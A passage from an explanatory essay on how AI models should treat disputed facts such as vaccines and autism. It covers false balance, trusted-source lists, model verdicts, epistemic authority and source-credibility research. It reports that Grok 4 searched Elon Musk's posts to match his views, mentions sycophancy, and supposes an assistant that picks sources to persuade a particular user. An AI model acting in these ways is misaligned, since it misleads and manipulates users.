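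The order applies to federal purchases, not to what a company offers the public. It allows a developer to build in partisan or ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and test results. Supporters of reporting should like this part, since it relies on showing people where a slant comes from.

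The order now works through procurement contracts. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for shutting the system down.

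This could become awkward on the vaccine question. A company that sells to the health department has to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information" conflicts. The department maintains that the CDC's new page is sound science, while the medical societies call it false. The model should tell users that the question is open if the CDC counts as reliable, and that there is no link if it doesn't. The order doesn't specify who decides which sources are reliable, and a vendor that wants to keep the department as a customer has a reason to agree with it.

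### Who counts as significant, and who counts as reliable

All these rules depend on somebody deciding which views are significant or which sources are reliable. "Significant" can refer to how many people hold a view, how powerful they are or how much they know. For vaccines and autism, these criteria give different results. The view that vaccines may cause autism is significant by public attention, since most American adults have heard a version of it, and by power, since the CDC now allows for it. But it has very little support among researchers who study the question.

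OpenAI and Wikipedia's editors both judge a view's significance by its support in reliable sources. This excludes views that are merely popular, but the assistant still has to decide which sources are reliable. It could trust the sources that most experts trust, which is deferring to expert consensus, or the sources whose claims it has checked and found accurate, which is weighing the evidence itself. Either way, it relies on one of the rival positions before it reports who says what.

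This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes reporting would free the company from making judgements, but reporting can still be worth doing. A company can judge sources in advance and publish its judgements, whereas it can't review millions of answers. Its mistakes also do less harm if the assistant also reports the other view. If an assistant wrongly ranks the CDC above the medical societies but reports both, the parent at least learns that paediatricians disagree.

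The CDC's position can also be worth mentioning even if it is weak evidence. A parent may be asking because the change was in the news. The assistant can say, "The CDC changed its page in November 2025, and medical societies say the new text is wrong." This explains why the parent has heard conflicting things without treating the two positions as equally well supported.

### False balance

Critics of reporting say it tends to produce false balance, which means presenting two views as if they had similar support when one has far more. Experiments on news articles partly support this concern. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 320 people to read one of four articles. The first presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, the second only the claims against, the third only the claims for, and the fourth covered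 an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The researchers' analysis suggested that these readers were less certain because they believed experts were divided.

An assistant could make the same error without saying anything false. "The CDC says studies have not ruled out a link, while the American Academy of Pediatrics says there is none" reports both positions accurately, but it also suggests that experts are evenly split.

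The usual reply is that a reporter can give each view weight in proportion to its support. But the assistant can't do this through length alone, and has to state the balance of opinion in words or numbers. If 97 out of 100 specialists reject a link, a proportional answer of 200 words would give the other three only six words, too few to explain what they think.

Reporting how many experts take each side may not be enough either if the report also quotes one expert from each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave all participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts overall than those who saw only the counts, and their ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with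 a strong consensus and issues without one.

*Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk* (Clarke, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) tested articles that covered both sides of the dispute over whether vaccines cause autism but also told readers which side had the stronger evidence. The results suggest that this can make readers more certain that vaccines are safe, by making them less likely to think scientists are divided.

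All three studies used news articles or short written comments. A user talking to an assistant can ask how many experts are on each side, which might reduce the effect, but only for users who think to ask. Until someone tests this, the safer design is to open with the state of expert opinion and then explain the minority view and why most specialists reject it. The parent might be told, "Researchers in several countries have looked for a link and not found one. The CDC now says that studies haven't ruled out a link, which is different from saying they found one."

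This is still mostly reporting, because the assistant describes what researchers found and what the CDC claims. But choosing the order and explaining the weakness in the CDC's wording comes close to giving a verdict. The assistant also can't report expert opinion it doesn't know. Probably nobody has surveyed sleep researchers about magnesium, for example, so the assistant may have to say that it doesn't know how their opinions divide.

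### Who writes the list of trusted sources

If an assistant needs a list of reliable sources, the user, an outside rater or the model's owner could supply it.

A list of sources chosen by the user best fits the idea of letting people decide for themselves. Google already offers versions of this. Its NotebookLM answers questions from documents the user provides, and since August 2025 its Preferred Sources feature has let people pick outlets to see more often among the top stories in search. The user knows which sources are on the list, and no company or government can quietly change it for everyone at once.

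But people can choose badly. A parent who trusts only the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense would get that group's answer in an assistant's calm tone. Levy's objection to Goldman, that tests of expertise can't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people, applies here. One compromise is for the assistant to use the parent's chosen sources but mention when they disagree with most specialists.

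A list that the user wrote also differs from one that the assistant guessed. An assistant with a memory of past conversations might work out that a parent distrusts vaccines and start favouring sources to match, even though the parent never chose them. Under OpenAI's current default, as Newsroom America describes it, the model should wait for an explicit request.

An outside rater can assess far more sources than a user has time for, and needn't share the interests of the company that built the model. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. On 12 May 2026 it announced that its ratings would appear inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown points out that the ratings come from NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, and aren't built into either chatbot.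 The extension's labels can warn subscribers about a bad source in an answer, but they don't stop the chatbot from using it, and people who don't pay don't see them.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because each report of chatbots citing poor sources also promotes its labels. Its analysts did the audit of election answers that *Politico* published in September, and *Politico* did not repeat the work. The count may still be right, and others could check it by looking up who owns the sites, but NewsGuard chose which sites and questions to test.

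Ratings of whole sites are also too coarse for a body like the CDC, whose reliability varies by topic. And a rater can become part of the political dispute. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, wrote to Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to question their dealings with NewsGuard, which he accused of helping to censor conservative views. People who did not already accept NewsGuard would not see a model that relied on it as neutral.

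The model's owner is in the best position to make a list of sources work, because it controls both the training and the search tool. It can remove a fraudulent site for every user within hours, and the public knows whom to blame for a mistake. But the owner's opinions may shape the list, as happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then answered "Israel". Grok's system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides when a controversial question required a search. Willison found no instruction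 in it to consult Musk.

xAI confirmed the behaviour a few days later. It explained that when people asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and match that. The company changed the instructions so that answers would come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

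Willison's question was about taking sides, not a contested fact, but a model could look up its owner's views on factual questions in the same way. If xAI's account is right, nobody had put Musk on a list of trusted sources, and the model treated him as one because it had learned who owned the company. Users found out only because Grok displayed its searches. If a model had instead absorbed such a preference during training, there would have been no search for users to see.

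Assistants' owners could make their choices of sources easier to challenge by publishing them. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources they have argued about repeatedly, with a verdict on each and links to the discussions. In 2017, they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable and that articles should mostly not cite it. The newspaper objected, and anyone can still read the arguments and try to reopen the question. An assistant's owner could publish a similar list and let users change it for themselves. The owner would have to accept that publishers would study the criteria and try to meet them superficially, and that politicians could see how their favourite outlets ranked.

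## The case for the model weighing the evidence and giving its own verdict

Supporters of the third position want the assistant to read the evidence behind its sources and tell the user what it concludes. A list of trusted sources, even a public one, determines whom the assistant will believe before the assistant reads anything.

Some of that reading requires little expertise. Suppose the parent's assistant opens the CDC's page on vaccines and autism and follows the references to reviews of the MMR vaccine. It can find the mismatch between those reviews and the agency's new position by comparing the texts. It can also look for newer studies that the CDC left out.

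Even philosophers who favour strong deference to experts allow for checks like these. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, discusses an example from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann accept that she may take her own observation into account, because on this question her method is as good as the astronomer's. Likewise, anyone who can read both an official page and the review it describes can check whether the description is correct. It is much harder to judge whether the reviewers corrected for the right differences between children, and there the case for the model giving its own verdict depends on how well it judges evidence.

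Supporters also argue that withholding a well-founded judgement misleads people, because listeners usually assume that someone who knows the answer will give it. If an assistant has found strong evidence against a link but tells the parent only that the CDC and the paediatricians disagree, the parent will reasonably conclude that the assistant found no good reason to favour either side.

A verdict is also useful where there is no consensus to follow and nobody prominent to quote. For example, an assistant that reads the trials on magnesium and sleep can tell the user that the evidence is thin and say which way it leans.

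### Models against professional forecasters

Forecasting is one of the clearest ways to measure how well models judge evidence, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The bots are automated systems built around language models. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

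Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places on the individual leaderboard, down from nine the season before.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute also lists the age of the human predictions as a caveat. Wilson's comparison avoids that problem because the professionals and bots forecast in the same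 season.

These results make it hard to argue that models can't weigh evidence, but they are weaker support for trusting a model's verdict on vaccines and autism. Wilson could identify the ten best bots because the questions had answers. A team of all 274 bots did far worse, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points. Nobody can score assistants this way on whether vaccines cause autism, so a parent can't know whether an assistant is more like the ten best bots or the full group.

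Developers also need known answers to improve their systems. One ForecastBench question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and climate data can settle it. To train a model on whether vaccines cause autism, a developer would first have to decide which answer to reward, and therefore whom to trust. If the developer rewarded agreement with the medical societies, the model's verdict would partly be deference to them.

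Disputes that have since been settled would make a better test. Researchers could give a model only the evidence available in July 2020 and ask whether COVID-19 was airborne. They would need a model trained on older text, because current models' training data includes the outcome.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

An epistemic authority is someone who is in a much better position than you to find out the truth about a subject, and who is able and willing to help you do so. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls an AI system that plays this role for its user an "artificial epistemic authority". Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be authorities and how far a person should follow one.

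The strongest form of deference is *preemption*. In the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's version, an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your own reasons and "is not simply added to them". The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz. If an authority is right more often than you are, following it every time gives you its error rate, and mixing in your own judgement risks bringing back your own mistakes. Under the *total evidence view*, the authority's word is instead a weighty reason that you add to the ones you already have.

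Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. An expert may not have considered something you know, and a system's record of success can tempt you to assume it has considered everything. People raised among bad authorities will keep following them, and an AI shows fewer signs of failure, such as hesitation, that might make them stop. Preemption also requires people to give up their own reasons, and a system that returns only a result gives them none to replace them. This last objection applies more to software that labels X-rays than to an assistant, because people can ask an assistant for its reasons, although the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

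Lange prefers a total evidence view with four exceptions to deference. The user should hold back if:

- the question lies outside the system's tested domain;
- the system shows bias or keeps making mistakes;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

A user who finds no exception accepts the answer, so in practice this kind of deference is closer to preemption with exceptions than to adding up reasons.

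For the parent, the last exception is the easiest to apply. If her child had a seizure after the first dose, she has information the assistant lacks, and she can add it and ask again. The exception for disagreement is much harder to use on contested facts, because there is always an organization people might trust that disagrees. The parent has to decide whether the CDC is "comparably reliable" on autism, which is Goldman's problem of judging experts from outside. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for being an authority. Medical imaging systems come closest because they do one narrow task and can go through clinical testing, while a general assistant's domain has no such limits.

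Whether any AI can be an authority depends partly on the definition. An authority is usually defined as having beliefs and knowledge, and many philosophers doubt that a language model has either. Rico Hauswald therefore proposes changing the definition. Mizrahi (2025) quotes him in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* as saying that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, which is reasonable insofar as they are reliable. This doesn't commit Hauswald to preemption, and Jäger lists him among the philosophers who think preemption is never the right response, even to a human.

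Mizrahi replies that if language models are "bullshit machines", their outputs deserve no such respect. In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. But a system can lack concern for truth and still be right very often, as the forecasting bots are, and Hauswald's account requires only reliability.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts because expertise requires understanding. It also argues that a person who uses an AI well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a related objection to comparing AI with experts. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

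Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that redefining terms helps much with the practical questions. Bell wants philosophers to reason about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. It may fail badly, for example, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A review panel's report is the same for every reader, but a model may give a parent who asks a suspicious question a different verdict from one who asks a neutral question.

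### A 70% reading against a 90% body

An assistant faces the same choice between preemption and total evidence when human experts contradict it. Suppose it starts at 50% on a claim and moves to 70% after reading the evidence. It then learns that an expert body that is right 90% of the time on such questions rejects the claim.

Under preemption, the assistant sets its own reading aside. The body would deny 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so its denial lowers the probability that this claim is true from 50% to 10%.

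Under the total evidence view, the assistant uses both. Its own reading multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, and the body's denial multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.9:

7/3 × 1/9 = 7/27

Odds of 7:27 are a probability of 7/34, or about 21%.

With either method, the assistant would side with the body and say no if it had to answer yes or no, so Raz's argument holds for that answer. But 21% is about twice 10%, and if the claim is that a drug damages the liver, a patient might want to know that the chance it is true is one in five, not one in ten. The difference also matters when more evidence arrives. Suppose an independent expert who is right 80% of the time now supports the claim, which multiplies the odds by 4. The assistant that kept its own reading moves to 28:27, just over 50%, while the one that discarded it moves only to 4:9, about 31%.

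An assistant that reads the evidence more accurately than the body can overrule it. If the assistant's reading justified 95% confidence, the odds would favour the claim 19:9, a probability of 68%. This is the strongest case for the assistant giving its own verdict, but it depends on the 95% being accurate. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will usually be wrong when it overrules good institutions.

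The body's 90% can also be wrong, because it describes how often the body is right when it works in its usual way. If the CDC's page on autism merely repeats the health secretary's opinion, the assistant should keep its own 70%. But the assistant needs a specific reason to think the body has departed from its usual way of working, or it could dismiss any institution that disagreed with it.

### When the model and the body read the same studies

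The 21% figure assumes that the assistant and the body make mistakes for unrelated reasons. That is unlikely if they read the same studies, because a flaw in those studies can mislead both.

Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the body is wrong. To average 70%, it must be right about 72% of the time when the body is right, and so wrong about 28% of the time. When the body denies a claim, the assistant therefore favours the claim in 50% of cases where it is true and about 28% of cases where it is false. The assistant's support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.5 / 0.28, or about 1.8, instead of 2.3. The probability that the claim is true falls from 21% to about 17%.

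If the assistant is right only 25% of the time when the body is wrong, that rate equals its false alarm rate. The ratio is then 1, so the answer is 10%, the same as under preemption. An assistant that still reported 21% would be counting the same studies twice, once through the body's denial and again through its own reading.

Double counting is harder to notice when the assistant's reading of the evidence agrees with the body's. If the assistant had read the evidence as 30% in favour, multiplying its odds by the body's would give 1:21, a probability below 5%. But if its reading only repeats what the body had already found in those studies, the probability should stay at the body's 10%, and the assistant would sound too sure that the claim is false.

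Jäger describes an argument by Katherine Dormandy that your own reason and an authority's word together support a claim better than the authority's word alone, provided that the two are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. Defenders of preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace your own reasons, answer that the authority has often considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. Their critics respond that "the authority believes this partly because of my reason" is a different reason from the reason itself. But it may still add no information, since two reports can be logically independent and come from the same study.

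A model can copy a forecast it is given almost exactly. Good Judgment cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. Averaging the model's forecasts with the market's would therefore have added almost no new information.

A developer could reduce double counting by having a copy of the model assess the studies with the body's name and conclusion removed, then comparing its assessment with the body's conclusion. This wouldn't help if the model had already learned that conclusion in training.

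### Checking the verdict and answering for it

A parent can't check how either an assistant or a committee weighed forty studies. Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. Conclusions drawn from data always carry some risk of error, even when humans do all the work, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI may be asking too much. Marchal and colleagues would base trust on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good epistemic conduct.

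Competence is hard to demonstrate on disputed facts, but an assistant can make its verdicts easier to falsify. If it tells the parent "The CDC's own page concedes that two reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism", she can open the page and check, which she can't do with "The evidence is against a link". The more specific answer also gives her a reason of her own, which partly answers Lange's worry about people giving up their reasons for a bare result. Löschke (2025) thinks in *Credible LLMs* that models acting as advisers should be designed to give credible reasons as well as reliable information. But a persuasive reason can be a bad one, and most parents will judge the explanation by how it sounds.

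Mizrahi also argues that a model can't be an authority because it can't take responsibility for its outputs. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) concludes that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where at least one person accepts responsibility for them. One reply is that people trust a thermometer because its makers tested it, even though nobody holds the thermometer responsible. But the makers of an assistant can't test its verdicts on disputed facts in the same way, so accountability matters more here. If an assistant misleads people about a drug's risks, they may never hear of the mistake.

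A company could take responsibility for its assistant's verdicts by publishing those on the most disputed questions, with the evidence for each and a record of corrections. Outside specialists could then object to particular verdicts. But the company would also become another institution with official positions on subjects like vaccines, and its users would be deferring to it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model's judgement comes from the sources it was trained on. *The epistemological consequences of llms* (2025) argues that language models only transmit knowledge that other people have justified, and lack the reflective knowledge needed to justify it themselves. If so, a model's apparent verdict is a report of what its training text mostly said, without the attribution that would show users this.

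Human experts also learn most of what they know from others, so learning from sources doesn't in itself disqualify a model from judging the evidence. It matters more whether the model can detect when those sources are wrong. Researchers can test this by giving it two versions of a study, one with the result reversed, and comparing its verdicts. They should choose a question with little other evidence, because on a heavily studied one, such as whether vaccines cause autism, a single reversed study should barely move a good judge. If the verdict stays the same on a thinly studied question, the model is probably repeating what it learned in training, and it would be more honest to begin its answer with "most medical sources hold that".

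## How much a source's name changes what people believe

An assistant that begins its answer with "most medical sources hold that" tells the parent where a claim comes from. This helps her only if the sources in an answer affect what she believes.

Psychologists were studying how prestigious names influence people's opinions in the 1930s. They usually attached a name to a statement and asked people whether they agreed, so the question reminded people who had said it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked for opinions without mentioning the source, which is closer to what happens when someone later uses an assistant's answer.

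### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles, each with the name of its author or publication at the end. They paired a source they expected students to trust with one they expected students to distrust:

- on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper;
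- on selling antihistamines without a prescription, a medical journal or a mass-circulation picture magazine;
- on whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, a government planning board's bulletin or a right-wing columnist;
- on whether television would close cinemas, *Fortune* magazine or a film gossip columnist.

Each article had two versions that used essentially the same facts, one arguing yes and the other no, and each source's name appeared under both. Some students therefore read that Oppenheimer thought the submarine was feasible, and others read that he didn't.

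Five days earlier, the students had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. It asked about the four topics and how trustworthy they found a long list of sources. About 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*, and ratings within the other pairs also differed widely. The students gave their opinions again straight after reading and, without warning, four weeks later. The 61 students who attended all three sessions read four articles each, which gave 244 cases, half with a trusted source and half with a distrusted one.

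The researchers counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net shift was 28 of 122 cases (23.0%) for trusted sources and 8 of 122 (6.6%) for distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the submarine article, with a net shift of 9 among the 25 students who read it under Oppenheimer's name and zero among the 36 who read it as coming from *Pravda*. On cinemas, the gossip columnist did better than *Fortune* by only one student.

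The names affected how the students judged the articles' reasoning, but not how much they learned. Among those who hadn't agreed with an article beforehand, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, and 37% when it came from a distrusted one. On a quiz about the articles' facts, the students got 84% right after reading trusted sources and 82% after distrusted ones, and the scores were still close four weeks later.

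The sources' names made a large difference at first but almost none four weeks later. By then, the net shift had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones, a rise that psychologists call the sleeper effect.

This was a small study of students at one university, and it had no group that read the articles without a named source. Hovland and Weiss acknowledge that they can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name raised belief or *Pravda*'s lowered it. This matters for assistants because the usual alternative to "the CDC states" is to make the claim with no source.

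### When the more credible source does worse

Many later experiments found the same immediate effect. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of them and concluded that a highly credible source generally persuades more than a less credible one, though under some conditions high credibility made a source less persuasive. Pornpitakpan groups the variables that change credibility's effect under source, message, channel, receiver and destination. Researchers had studied message and receiver variables most, so it was already clear by 2004 that a name's effect depends on the message it is attached to and on who is reading.

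*The effect of source expertise* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 comparisons between health claims made by experts and by ordinary users on social media. Experts were slightly more persuasive on average, by 0.20 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who saw the expert's post would be more persuaded than the average person who saw the ordinary user's. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.39, and results varied greatly between studies. Organisations such as the CDC were not clearly more persuasive than individual doctors.

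In some of these studies, the expert did worse than the layperson. Lee and Sundar found that a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's when the account had many followers, but less persuasive when it had few. Walther and colleagues found a similar reversal with advice on HIV testing, where an expert who recommended an unavailable testing app did worse than a non-expert who gave the same advice. Two other studies found no such interaction, so Simmonds and colleagues call the evidence tentative. It does suggest that an assistant can't make a useless recommendation convincing by adding a hospital's name, and that doing so might make it less convincing.

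Simmonds and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the small average effect. Ordinary users may be persuasive because they have lived with an illness themselves, readers may doubt that an expert online is genuine, or readers may not notice who is speaking. An assistant could make a source easier to notice by naming it at the start of the sentence instead of in a small link at the end. But that wouldn't persuade readers who doubt the source, and might put them off further.

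### When readers rely on the name

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, from the 1980s, explains when people rely on a source's name. People who are able and motivated to think about a message take the central route to persuasion and judge the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and go by something easier to process, such as the author's credentials, the number of arguments or how many people agree.

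In Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model*, people think only as hard as they need to to feel confident enough. Some readers get that confidence from a simple rule such as "experts can be trusted" and stop there. Both models predict that a source's name matters most to people who lack the ability or motivation to think about the message.

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) tested this prediction in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They collected 54 data sets, including Hovland and Weiss's. In each, researchers had presented a message under a credible or non-credible name and measured opinions at least twice afterwards. The follow-up came about two weeks later on average.

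The prediction held only for people who had no prior attitude toward the subject. The table shows how much more persuasive the credible name was, in standard deviations.

| Readers | Straight after the message | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
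| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people without a prior attitude, the source's name mattered significantly more to those with less knowledge. When people already had an attitude, the difference between those with more and less knowledge was too small to distinguish from chance. They could answer from their existing opinion, whether or not they were able to think hard about the message.

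Repeating the message had a similar effect. When people with no prior attitude saw a message once, the credible name had an advantage of 0.78, which fell to 0.27 by the follow-up. When they saw it more than once, the advantage started lower, at 0.53, but fell only to 0.37. Kumkale and colleagues infer that these readers had formed an opinion from the content and so needed the name less. Some of the studies also included a group that saw the message with no source, and its opinions fell by only 0.07 over the same interval, so the extra belief that came from a name wore off much faster than the belief that came from the arguments.

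These comparisons are between separate studies, not within a single experiment. The researchers inferred from the topic whether people had prior attitudes, assuming, for instance, that most people have a view on gun control and nobody has one on a fictitious product. Studies of fictitious products may differ from studies of gun control in other ways.

### Asking about an unfamiliar subject

By June 2026, 29% of American adults were using AI chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month, according to KFF. Many of their questions probably put them in the top row of the table. Someone who asks whether magnesium helps with sleep may have no opinion on it, know little about the research and read a short answer once. Even if they care a great deal about sleeping better, that doesn't give them the knowledge to judge a trial. The assistant's one- or two-sentence summary of the trials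 also leaves them few arguments to assess. If the answer names a famous hospital, that name may be much of the reason they believe it.

The parent asking about vaccines and autism has probably heard the claim before and may already have a view on it, so the table suggests that a source's name would move them less. But Kumkale and colleagues note that people who distrust their own attitudes may give more weight to new information, and KFF polling found that most Americans were unsure about the MMR claim. A hesitant parent could therefore be swayed more by a trusted name than someone with a firm opinion.

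This pattern is a problem for the view that assistants should report who says what and let the user choose, because attribution most affects the people least able to tell whether a source is reliable. A user who knows nothing about magnesium is unlikely to know which sleep researchers to trust either.

Assistants also have a reason to explain the evidence even when they defer to experts. A parent who accepts that vaccines don't cause autism only because a medical society says so may be less sure of it two weeks later. If the assistant also tells her that researchers in seven countries looked for a link and didn't find one, she has something to remember besides the name. A user who talks an answer through with an assistant may rely on names less than the table suggests, but the experiments didn't test this because readers couldn't ask questions.

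### False claims under trusted names

If a trusted name makes a true claim more believable, it may do the same for a false one. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,580 WhatsApp users in Britain. Each person saw a mock-up of a forwarded message, either true or false, about climate change or voter identification. It carried either the BBC News logo and a link or no source. One false message claimed that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century.

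People rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true). The BBC label raised the average rating from 1.75 to 1.95, slightly more than the difference between false messages (1.77) and true ones (1.93). False messages with the BBC label averaged 1.89 and true messages with no source averaged 1.84, a difference well within the margin of error. Vaccari and colleagues found no sign that the label helped people tell true messages from false ones.

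This experiment included the no-name condition that Hovland and Weiss lacked, and it shows that a trusted name can increase belief. But the effect was small. The label explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and the average rating in every group was close to "I am not sure".

The label also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information. Attribution is a safeguard only if the assistant reports its sources accurately, because wrongly attributing a claim to the CDC could make an error more believable and discourage questions that might expose it.

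*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Xie and Li in which 120 people found misleading AI-generated health news harder to detect when it came from authoritative sources. The research summary in KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) adds that attributing false claims to such sources can make people more willing to share them. The evidence on sharing is less consistent than the evidence on belief. In the BBC experiment, the effect on sharing was too weak to pass the researchers' threshold, and Simmonds and colleagues found that people shared experts' posts more in seven comparisons, less in four and about equally in six.

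Even a correct attribution can mislead. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods*, reports that social media users who often share fake news also share accurate articles from reputable outlets when those articles seem to support a false story. An assistant could mislead readers in a similar way by accurately quoting one sentence from a scientific review but leaving out the review's conclusion.

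Trusted names can also help correct errors. The 2026 review also describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which corrections from a government health authority persuaded the 543 participants more than the same kind of correction from a chatbot or an unnamed source. On that evidence, an assistant correcting a health myth would do better to name the authority than to rely on its own word. But the result is an average that depends on how many participants trusted the government.

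### One institution, two readers

In July 2026, KFF reported that Americans were divided over whether federal health agencies provide reliable information. Trust in these agencies had fallen substantially since 2020, though trust in the CDC had held steady for the past six months. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of research on who believes false health claims, treats trust in science and medicine as one factor that determines whether a person accepts or rejects the same message.

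The Trump administration warned that taking Tylenol during pregnancy can cause autism, although there was no evidence of a causal link. KFF began polling a day later and found that 77% of the public had heard the claim. 4% thought it was definitely true and 35% definitely false, while most people were somewhere in between. Belief was closely tied to party, but the poll can't separate the effect of the administration's name from everything else that Republicans and Democrats had heard. That would take an experiment in which people see the same claim with and without the name.

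Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment that Tsang ran in Hong Kong in 2021. Participants saw a WhatsApp post about the police response to protests against an extradition bill, attributed to a pro-opposition news outlet, an online forum or nobody. Across the whole sample, the source made no difference to whether people thought the story was false. But seeing the pro-opposition outlet's name did affect the judgment of the bill's supporters, presumably by making them more suspicious.

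The same source's name can raise one person's confidence in a claim and lower another's. Suppose three parents are each 50% confident in a claim, and an assistant tells them that the CDC supports it. The first thinks the CDC is right about 80% of the time on such questions, so her confidence rises to 80%. The second thinks the CDC would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so she stays at 50%. The third thinks the CDC is right only 40% of the time, so her confidence falls to 40%. The average rises only to about 57%, even though the first parent's confidence rose by 30 percentage points and the third's fell by 10.

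Naming the CDC can also hurt the second parent. If the assistant had explained the evidence without mentioning the agency, she might have found it convincing and moved to 65%. When the assistant names the CDC, she may dismiss the explanation along with the source, much as the Yale students found the same reasoning less justified when it came from a source they distrusted.

An assistant usually doesn't know which of these parents it is talking to, so it could name several independent bodies that different people trust and give at least one reason that doesn't depend on trusting any of them. The second and third parents then wouldn't get an answer that rests on a single name they reject.

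If the assistant knew which sources a user trusted, it could cite whichever name that user was most likely to believe. This might well be more persuasive, but the assistant would be choosing sources for their credibility with one person rather than their reliability, and the method would work just as well when its answer was wrong.

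## What happens when people forget the source

A parent who reads an assistant's answer about vaccines may argue about it with a relative two months later. By then she may remember a claim from the answer but not who made it. If she trusted the source, she has lost one reason to believe the claim, but if she distrusted the source or the assistant added a warning, she may have lost her reason to doubt it.

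Hovland and Weiss saw a delayed rise in belief in claims from distrusted sources, which is called the sleeper effect. The effect can also follow other *discounting cues*, signs that people should not believe a message, such as an editor's note withdrawing an article. Assistants often repeat doubtful claims with a warning, so it matters whether people remember the warning as long as they remember the claim.

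### From an army film to failed replications

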